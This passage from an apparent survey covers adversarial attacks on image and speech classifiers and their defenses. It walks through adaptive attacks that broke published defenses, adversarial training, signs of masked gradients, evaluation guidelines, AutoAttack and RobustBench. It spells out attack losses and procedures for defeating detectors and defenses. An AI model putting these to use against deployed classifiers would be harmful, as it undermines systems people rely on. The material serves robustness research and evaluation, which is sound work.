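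The first version of the attack tried 1,000 evenly spread values of $\alpha$. This took several minutes per image, because the detector runs PGD on every image it checks, and the search was sometimes too coarse to find a value that worked. A binary search fixed both problems. It starts halfway between the original image and $x'$, then moves towards the original if the example is too deep in the wrong class, or towards $x'$ if it is too sensitive to noise. The published description reverses these two moves, presumably by mistake. After 14 halvings, the search has narrowed $\alpha$ to an interval of 0.00006. If an example fails both tests, the attack generates a new $x'$ and starts again.

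The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet under the original threat model, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. The attack needs only the results of the detection tests, not gradients through them. A simple search was also easier to debug, because when the first version failed on some images, Tramèr's group could try a finer spacing and immediately see that the spacing had been the problem.

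### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Tramèr's group found the defense by Yin, Rohde and Kolouri harder to break, and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The defense trains a separate detector $h_i$ for each class $i$. Each detector learns to give high scores to natural images of its class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has perturbed those images to raise the score. Only the images from other classes are perturbed during training.

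There are two ways to use the detectors. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the system rejects the image if that class's detector gives a score below a threshold. In the generative version, the detectors act as the classifier. The system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

Yin and colleagues tested the detectors individually and then designed an attack for the whole system. They first tried the combined function that Carlini and Wagner had used on detectors in 2017, but the search got stuck. The highest logit among the wrong classes kept switching between positive and negative while the detectors went on rejecting the image. The function works as intended only while the classifier's largest logit is positive, which may explain the problem. For the integrated version, they replaced it with a loss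 in two stages:

$$L(x', y) = \begin{cases} \max_{i\ne y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y & \text{if the classifier still predicts } y \\ \max_{i\ne y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack's first stage fools the classifier, and its second stage raises the highest score from any wrong class's detector. But the system uses only the predicted class's detector. Suppose the classifier now labels a cat as a dog, the dog detector gives −6, the truck detector gives −2, and the threshold is 0. The second stage targets the truck score because it is higher. Even if that score reaches 1, the system will reject the image because the dog score is still −6.

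One could raise the score of whichever class the classifier currently predicts, but then any progress is lost when the prediction changes from one wrong class to another. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by fixing a target class $t$ in advance:

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} M_t(x') & \text{if } M_t(x') < \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad M_t(x') = Z(x')_t - \max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i .$$

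The attack first gives the target class a small lead $\kappa$ in the classifier, then uses the rest of the budget on the one detector that matters. The lead makes the label less likely to flip back, and a larger one wouldn't help because the system ignores the classifier's confidence. Against the generative version, the attack uses the same loss with detector scores in place of the classifier's logits, which fixes the error in the cat example.

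Tramèr's group ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. These lower figures may be close to the true values, because doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point, and nothing in the design seemed likely to mask gradients. The group acknowledged that this evidence did not prove the figures were accurate.

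They also suggested training all the detectors on perturbed images. The existing training keeps the wrong detectors' scores low on these images, but it never requires the right detector's score to stay high. An attacker can therefore succeed partly by lowering the right detector's score, which the change might prevent.

### One target at a time

A multi-targeted attack runs a separate attack for every wrong class and succeeds if any of the runs does. The attack is still untargeted overall, but each run has a fixed goal. Gowal and colleagues studied the method in 2019, and Tramèr's group used it against several defenses, including the one based on error-correcting codes.

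Fixing the target class makes it easier to write a consistent loss, as with Yin's defense. Trying each incorrect class in a separate run keeps one unreachable class from stalling the whole attack, and no run wastes steps alternating between two classes. But this requires nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

A multi-targeted attack also broke the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020 as a replacement for cross-entropy in training. Their network turns an image $x$ into features $g(x)$. Each class $i$ has a fixed center $\mu_i$, and training pulls the features of every image towards the center of its class. The defense classifies an image by picking the class whose center is nearest to $g(x)$.

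Pang and colleagues treated the negative distances $-\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2$ as logits and attacked them with the usual cross-entropy loss. The model kept 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, an unusually large gap. Similar gaps in defensive distillation had made the gradient vanish. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had fixed attacks on defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only to 18% here.

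Tramèr's group then dropped the logits and worked from the classification rule. If the defense picks the nearest center, the attacker should move the features towards the center of a wrong class, so they minimized

$$\|g(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class $t$ in turn. This loss has no softmax that could round its gradient to zero. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. The theory behind the training method takes up much of the original paper, but the attackers needed only the rule that the finished network applies.

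### One term out of four

In 2019, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma published a defense that uses generative classifiers, which model how images of each class arise instead of only separating the classes. For each class, the version that Tramèr's group attacked encodes the image as a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, draws ten random lists from it, and tries to reconstruct both the image and the label from each list. Each list's score combines the error in the image, the error in the label, and the list's probability under each of two distributions. The class's logit is the average score over the ten lists. A detector also rejects images whose class probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class.

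As with the defense based on error-correcting codes, the original attacks failed to bring accuracy to 0% even at a budget of 0.5 (here on MNIST), which suggested that they searched poorly. Tramèr's group tried a few thousand random noise patterns on each image, and accuracy fell below 50%, mainly because the classifier's random draws made it misclassify even an unchanged image in 5% to 10% of runs.

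Comparing the four terms across classes showed that three of them hardly varied, so only the label error affected which class the model predicted. A more reliable attack ran PGD on that term alone and used 100 draws instead of 10 to steady the gradient. It reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (with a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (8/255). The detector caught only 20% of these examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack did not try to evade it.

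Tramèr's group first added the detector's score to the objective, but this was slow and did not work, so they turned to feature matching. On CIFAR-10, the defense takes its input from the features of an ordinary pretrained network. Making those features resemble the features of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked in about 90% of runs. The group then fixed the model's random draws, which did not affect its accuracy, and used an attack that optimized the label error and stopped as soon as the detector accepted the image. This attack succeeded 100% of the time, which showed that the earlier failures came from random variation in the classifier.

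### Transcribing half a recording

Consistency can also depend on a small detail, such as which texts the attacker compares. Temporal dependency, a 2019 defense by Yang, Li, Chen and Song, detects adversarial recordings that make a speech recognition system transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result differs by too many letters from the beginning of the full transcript. In the version that is hardest to attack, the length of the first part is random, between 20% and 80% of the recording.

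The defense's own paper included an attack that targeted both transcripts together, which was nearly what Tramèr's group would have done. But the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. An attacker with no limit can replace the recording entirely, so the attack must have had an error. Its code was not public, and Tramèr's group could not find the error.

They wrote their own version. Let $t$ be the sentence the attacker wants, $f$ the speech recognition system and $x'_{\text{pre}}$ the first part of the altered recording. The attack minimizes

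$$L\big(f(x'), t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}}\big),$$

where $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the beginning of the wanted sentence, cut to the length of the first part's current transcript. It would be a mistake to use the beginning of the full recording's current transcript instead. Early in the attack, that transcript is still wrong, so the second term would pull the first part towards words that the first term is trying to remove.

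Because the length was random, the attack was optimized to work on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once. It then also worked for lengths in between. Every attack produced the chosen sentence and passed the detector. The largest change to any sample in a recording had a median of 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 for a system with no defense.

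## Why adversarial training held up, and what happened when defenses were added to it

Two of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated kept their claimed robustness, and both were forms of adversarial training. The better-known one comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues also set out the standard version of PGD.

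### The min-max problem

Ordinary training searches for network weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on natural images. Mądry and colleagues wanted the loss to be small on the worst image that an attacker could make from each natural one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization attacks the model by searching for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimization trains the model to reduce that loss. If the highest loss within the budget around an image is close to zero, no allowed perturbation of that image can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

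Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, it works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image to raise the current network's loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, using the original labels.
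4. Take the next batch and attack the changed network in the same way.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory, justifies this because following the gradient that lowers the loss at its highest point in a region also lowers the highest loss in that region. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the loss of these networks has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, though, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

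Adversarial training therefore depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. In networks trained with logit squeezing, by contrast, only a few starts in thousands reached a high loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

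Adversarial training also needs large networks. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images, while a robust one has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, which requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned only to give every image the same label, though the same networks could learn to classify natural images well. For CIFAR-10 they used a network with layers ten times wider than usual.

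The wide network classified 87.3% of natural test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory" and invited others to attack their released networks.

### Claims that the attackers could not refute

Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to the claimed 46%, and could not invalidate the claim. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients and noted that the original evaluation had already included all their tests for the problem. In that evaluation, PGD lowered accuracy more than a single-step attack did. It also lowered accuracy more than adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which left it at 64.2%. When a defense obfuscates its gradients, single-step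 and transfer attacks often do more damage than PGD.

This result serves as a control for the other eight. The adversarially trained network faced the same attackers at the same budget of 0.031 and still classified nearly half of the images correctly. The failures of thermometer encoding and PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 therefore reflect weaknesses in those defenses, rather than a budget too large for any classifier to withstand or the ability of skilled attackers to break anything.

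Later tests largely support the claim. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack on every model, lists the Mądry model at 44.04%. Stronger attacks have lowered the original figure by less than two percentage points.

The other defense that held up was cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues. It trains one network, uses an iterative attack to make adversarial examples against it, and adds them to the training set of a second network. The second network also trains on examples made against itself, but only with single-step attacks, which saves time. An extra term in the loss keeps the logits of natural and adversarial images close.

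Na and colleagues had tested their cascade-trained network with the Carlini-Wagner attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this meaningfully, and list 15% in their summary. Mądry's method keeps over 70% at the same budget, so cascade training survived mainly because Na and colleagues had measured it properly and claimed little. Athalye and colleagues did not re-evaluate the two ICLR 2018 defenses that came with a mathematical proof of robustness.

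### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training can itself produce masked gradients if the attack inside the loop is too weak. Suppose the loop uses the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 8. This attack changes every pixel by the full amount, up or down, so the network never trains on anything in between. The loss along the attack's direction might then develop like this:

| Change along the attack's direction | Loss before training | Loss after training |
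|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural image) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 (where the attack lands) | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Training lowered the loss at 8, the only perturbed point it used. The loss at 4, which the objective did not include, has risen to 3.0, so the network gives the correct class a probability of about 5% there. The one-step attack now fails and the training loss is low, but PGD moves 2 units at a time, so it can stop at 4 and find the adversarial example.

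During adversarial training, the network can lower its loss either by classifying the perturbed images correctly or by causing the attack to produce harmless ones. Training favors neither. If the attack reliably finds the perturbed image with the highest loss, only correct classification can lower the training loss, because the attack has not missed a more harmful image.

Mądry and colleagues observed this failure when they trained with the one-step method at large budgets. The networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples the method produces, did poorly on natural images and had no robustness to PGD. One-step training works reasonably well at small budgets, because the loss around an image is often nearly linear and one step lands close to where PGD would.

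Measurements on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, fit this account. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a one-step method called N-FGSM with training on 10-step PGD, using an 18-layer network and testing with AutoAttack:

| Budget | One-step training | 10-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.68% | 23.78% |
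| 12/255 | 14.57% | 15.61% |
| 16/255 | 10.30% | 10.93% |
| 32/255 | 0.00% | 4.13% |

The method that takes less compute is about one point behind until the perturbation budget reaches 32/255, where it loses all its robustness. On CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255, 10-step training gave the same kind of network 46.95% robust accuracy.

### Defenses combined with adversarial training

Many designers combined their defense with adversarial training and reported that the combination worked better than either one alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The next table lists cases from the re-evaluations and from RobustBench, all at a budget of about 8/255. For the last four rows, the initial figure is the AutoAttack result and the final one comes from an additional attack suited to the defense. A dash means the re-evaluation included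 no figure.

| Added to adversarial training | Dataset | Initial figure | After a stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | – | no gain | 47% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | 46.95% |
| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10 | 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
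| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on a 2024 network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, made adversarial training less effective because it weakened the attack used in training. Buckman and colleagues trained with their own search over possible encodings instead of PGD. The network learned to resist that search, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy when they used it. Their BPDA attack found adversarial examples that the search did not find and that were unlike anything the network had trained on. The original paper already contained evidence that the search was weak. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, so an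 attack that needed no access to the defended network did better than the white-box search.

k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, destroyed the benefit of adversarial training almost completely. A training loop that relies on such a network's erratic gradients probably sees few of the worst images. The 46.95% for comparison comes from the 18-layer network mentioned above, which is close in design to the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked but not identical. That difference hardly matters when the combined defense scores 0.16%.

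Tramèr and colleagues also link this problem to ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, and to the asymmetrical training of Yin and colleagues. They recommend training against a strong adaptive attack. A designer who can't build one has no good reason to expect adversarial training to work with the new component.

The MeanSparse results need a different explanation, because MeanSparse modifies a network that has already finished adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages. Under AutoAttack, the network then seems to gain one to two percentage points of accuracy. When the attack uses BPDA to get past the new step, accuracy falls slightly below that of the unmodified network. For the 2024 network, the shortfall is 61 of 10,000 test images, but the modified network faced an extra attack that the original did not. These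 figures don't firmly establish that MeanSparse does harm, but they leave no evidence of a benefit.

The neural ODE defense, which adds a block that processes features as a continuous flow, had a larger apparent gain, almost five points. The gain disappeared when testers made adversarial examples on the underlying network and used them against the defended one.

### What adversarial training costs

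Every step of adversarial training includes an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual 10-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described adversarial training as difficult at ImageNet scale, but researchers have since trained many ImageNet models this way.

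Robust networks also make more mistakes on natural images. Mądry's wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, compared with 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for the robust models on RobustBench by looking up the accuracy of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average accuracy on natural images | Average gap to a matched ordinary network |
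|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points |

The comparison is rough because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from other publications, and more than half of the CIFAR-10 matches are only approximate. But the gap was 7.92 points on the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, so the approximate matches don't seem to be the cause. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain, since the gap on exact matches there is 13.96 points.

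The protection is also narrow. Training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 never includes an image in which a few pixels change by 100, so nothing in training teaches the network to handle one. Athalye and colleagues noted that such training gives only limited robustness under other distance metrics. A larger $L_\infty$ budget can also defeat it. The accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network fell sharply just above 0.3, the budget used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor scaling to larger models, poor transfer to other threat models and lower accuracy on natural images as the method's main limitations.

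### The best robust accuracy so far

The Mądry model ranked 79th on RobustBench in April 2026. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on natural images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted all date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard gained no new record in 2025. Bunzel calls the MeanSparse version the most robust because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the BPDA result puts it below the network it modifies.

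Bartoldson's model still trains on PGD examples, with ten steps of size 2. Its higher accuracy comes largely from more data and computation. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic ones from image generators and trained a much larger network. The training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They chose the sizes of the network and dataset by training hundreds of smaller combinations and fitting a formula to the results. Using the formula, they also found a model that beat the previous record holder in its family by about one percentage point, with less than a third as many weights and the same amount of training computation.

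The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computation one adds. To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 adversarial test images that had fooled their best network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like another class. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can therefore do more damage to an image than researchers usually assume. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

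Three labellers from the same team are a small sample, so the agreement between their average and the predicted limit could be partly luck. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That estimate extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run, and a better training method or network design would change it.

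## Warning signs, guidelines and standard attack suites

Mądry and colleagues checked their network for masked gradients before anyone else attacked it. Most researchers whose defenses were broken did not, although many of their papers contained results that could not be right. A reader can often spot such results without running any code.

### Five signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing because the gradients are masked:

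1. **One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** An iterative attack in the white-box setting should do at least as well as a single step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could simply run the same attack.
3. **Attacks without a limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time.** With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class.
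4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Even 100,000 random points are a vanishingly small share of the allowed images, and random noise changes a model's scores far less than a perturbation aligned with the gradient.
5. **A larger budget does not help the attacker.** A larger budget allows every image that the smaller one allows, and more.

Some of the defenses already described show these signs. A one-step attack succeeded more often against random resizing and padding than an iterative attack did. Adversarial examples made on a network without the defense fooled thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning more often than the white-box attacks in the original papers did.

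A warning sign shows that something is wrong with the test, but it doesn't always show the cause. The Carlini-Wagner attack did badly against random resizing partly because it stops just past a class boundary. Random noise fooled Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifier mainly because the classifier's random draws made it unreliable. Both signs still justified a closer look.

The defense based on error-correcting codes fails the third check, because it kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. The steep accuracy curve that Verma and Swami cited as evidence of robustness shows only that the defense passes the fifth check. A tester can make the third check simpler by setting the budget to 1. Every pixel can then take any value, so the attacker can turn any picture into any other, and accuracy should be 0% for any classifier that uses more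 than one label.

The fifth check is easy to pass. PixelDefend's reported accuracy fell steadily as the budget rose, as expected of a sound defense, but the attacks used to measure it ignored the purification step.

Readers can also compare the results of different attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that in the k-Winners-Take-All paper, attacks designed to minimize Euclidean distance did nearly as well as PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit. Such attacks are poorly suited to that limit and should have left accuracy much higher than PGD did, so the close results suggested that PGD had performed badly. The paper also had no plot of accuracy against budget, which made masking harder to spot.

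Some papers report too few results to reveal warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the evaluation of The Odds Are Odd, which detects adversarial examples by how logits change under noise, partly because the paper reported little beyond detection rates. They suggested that reporting so little might itself be a warning sign.

### A defense that passed all five checks

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of five warning signs might not cover every case of masked gradients. Popovic and colleagues cite eight later papers that nevertheless used the list as a sufficient test, claiming that a defense with none of the signs did not owe its robustness to obfuscated gradients.

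Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. According to the paper that introduced it, the defense shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues relied on that result instead of repeating the checks. Their measurements do agree with it on the first sign, because ten steps of PGD lowered accuracy more than one step did.

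The table extends the earlier comparison with a noise-free network by adding a larger budget and a second type of network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and DeiT-S is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
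| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Popovic and colleagues tested five ways of adding noise to ResNet-50 and three to DeiT-S. All of them appeared to help under ordinary PGD, but they left the networks less robust than the noise-free versions when the attack averaged its gradients.

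The five signs probably failed to reveal this problem because most of them rely on comparing attacks with one another. Noise that weakens every gradient attack by a similar amount doesn't change their ranking, so PGD still beats a single-step attack and a larger perturbation budget still lowers accuracy. The comparison with a noise-free network did reveal the problem.

The noise may also have changed what the networks learned. At 4/255, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on natural images from 78.12% to 82.02%, and the network may have lost some robustness as a result. That would help explain why its robust accuracy fell below the baseline instead of returning to it.

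Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases. The signs are useful for rejecting a claim, but their absence is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Guidelines for testing a defense

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues also recommended that a paper state exactly what the attacker knows, because researchers use terms such as "grey-box" in different ways. The architecture, weights, training method, training data and random values drawn at test time can each be known or secret. If the weights are secret, the paper should also say whether the attacker may query the model and what the model returns. Athalye and colleagues consider a threat model convincing only if the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

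The claim should be specific enough for someone else to refute. Athalye and colleagues give as an example a claim of 90% accuracy within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. To test such a claim, other researchers need every setting of the defense, preferably with code and a trained model. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, complete code was available for four of the nine defenses.

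They also recommend combining attacks image by image. For a set of attacks $\mathcal A$ and $N$ test images, a paper should report

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x)) = y\big],$$

which counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack on it. Papers often give the accuracy under each attack separately and treat the lowest figure as the result. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 0%.

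If the designer changes the defense after an attack, the attacker has to start again with the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a machine learning test set, which researchers should use only after they finish adjusting a model. If designers tune a defense until one attack fails, they have shown only that it withstands that attack.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded this kind of advice into a longer guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which they planned to keep updating. The team of nine included people who had broken defenses and people who had worked on defenses that others broke, such as Nicolas Papernot (defensive distillation) and Ian Goodfellow (thermometer encoding and adversarial logit pairing).

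The guide includes a checklist. Among other things, authors should:

- state a precise threat model and test the defense with adaptive attacks;
- report accuracy on natural images as well as under attack;
- plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to a budget at which the model does no better than guessing;
- check that more attack steps would not change the result;
- try attacks that need no gradients and attacks transferred from another model;
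- release the code and the trained model.

These checks show whether an attack has been run properly, but someone still has to think of the right attack. Tramèr and colleagues later broke defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks with an unsuitable loss, and running those attacks for longer would not have helped. They also advise authors to move tests against oblivious attackers to an appendix, because these tests can serve as a basic check but distract from the adaptive attacks that matter.

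### Planting an adversarial example

A failed attack is hard to interpret because there may have been no adversarial example to find. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) removed this uncertainty by modifying the defended network so that every test image has a known adversarial example, then checking whether the attack can find one.

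The test keeps most of the network and replaces only its final classification layer. For a single image $x$, it works roughly as follows:

1. Sample many points close to $x$ and label them, together with $x$ itself, as class 0.
2. Choose a point at the edge of the perturbation budget and label it as class 1.
3. Train a new final layer to separate the two classes, using the features that the existing network computes.
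4. Run the attack from $x$ and see whether it finds an allowed image that the new layer assigns to class 1.

The point from step 2 is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that fails has missed an example that exists. The tester repeats this for many images and calculates how often the attack succeeds. The planted examples must also be hard enough to find that random guessing usually fails. Because the modified network keeps the original feature layers, any masking in those layers will hinder the attack in the test as well.

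The test works like a positive control, where a technician checks that an instrument can detect a substance by running a sample known to contain it. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses. The original attacks failed it for eleven of them, while the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses passed.

An attack that passes the test could still miss the unmodified network's adversarial examples, which may be harder to find than the planted ones. The test also needs adjusting for defenses that reject inputs or have no ordinary final layer to replace. But failing the test is clear evidence that the attack is too weak, and researchers can run it before they publish a defense.

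### AutoAttack

Many of the failed evaluations used PGD with a poor step size, too few steps or an unsuitable loss. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget.

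The version that became standard consists of:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- **targeted APGD**, which uses a different loss and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn;
- **targeted FAB**, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients and instead changes randomly placed squares of the image, keeping a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

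AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another, passing only the images that survive to the next attack. It therefore counts an image as robust only if it survives all four, as Athalye and colleagues recommended. The four attacks fail for different reasons, unlike the three close variants of PGD in the Ensemble Diversity paper. For example, Square Attack can still make progress when the gradient is useless.

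The step size in APGD starts at twice the budget, so at 8/255 the first step is 16/255, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after 22 steps, then after 41, 57 and 70, and at shorter intervals after that. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
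2. The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far and continues from there. Large early steps help it get past small peaks in the loss, and smaller later steps let it settle near a high one. Tramèr and colleagues had to find a better step size for Ensemble Diversity by hand.

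The new loss addresses the vanishing gradients that had defeated cross-entropy on defensive distillation. Let $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ be the largest and third-largest logits. The difference of logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i\ne y} Z(x)_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}} .$$

The ratio is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. Suppose the right answer is cat, and the logits are 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for truck. The ratio is $-(8-5)/(8-1) \approx -0.43$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives the same value, $-300/700$, so larger logits do not weaken the attack. The same scaling would make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

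The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The targeted version of APGD uses a similar ratio that compares the right class with the target class. However, a loss on the logits cannot help if rounding occurs earlier in the network, as it did with error-correcting codes.

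Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, the measured robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. They used the same settings throughout, so finding these gaps did not require an expert to study each defense.

AutoAttack is a fixed attack, so it cannot adapt to a defense. Transferred examples, for instance, fooled the stable neural ODE more often than AutoAttack did. The suite also isn't enough on its own to test randomized defenses, though its software includes a separate version that averages gradients. AutoAttack's standard settings are most reliable for deterministic networks with ordinary gradients.

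### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench limits entries to models that AutoAttack can test properly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who created it, set three conditions:

| Condition | Reason | Examples of defenses it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input | Gradient attacks cannot make progress otherwise | Thermometer encoding, bit-depth reduction |
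| The same input must always give the same output | A single gradient or a single prediction can mislead the attack | Stochastic activation pruning, random resizing, ME-Net |
| The model may not run an optimization loop to make a prediction | The loop makes gradients expensive or unusable | Defense-GAN, total variance minimization |

The conditions exclude defenses because a standard attack that uses little compute would probably overestimate their robustness and place them too high on the list. An excluded defense is not necessarily weak, but a designer with a sound randomized defense has to establish its robustness some other way.

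The two ICLR 2018 defenses that held up, both forms of adversarial training, meet these conditions, while most of the defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients do not. But some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 also meet them. Ensemble Diversity is deterministic, has ordinary gradients and runs no optimization loop. k-Winners-Take-All also fits this description, although its gradients are useful only over very small distances. The conditions exclude some common causes of masking, and AutoAttack has to handle the rest.

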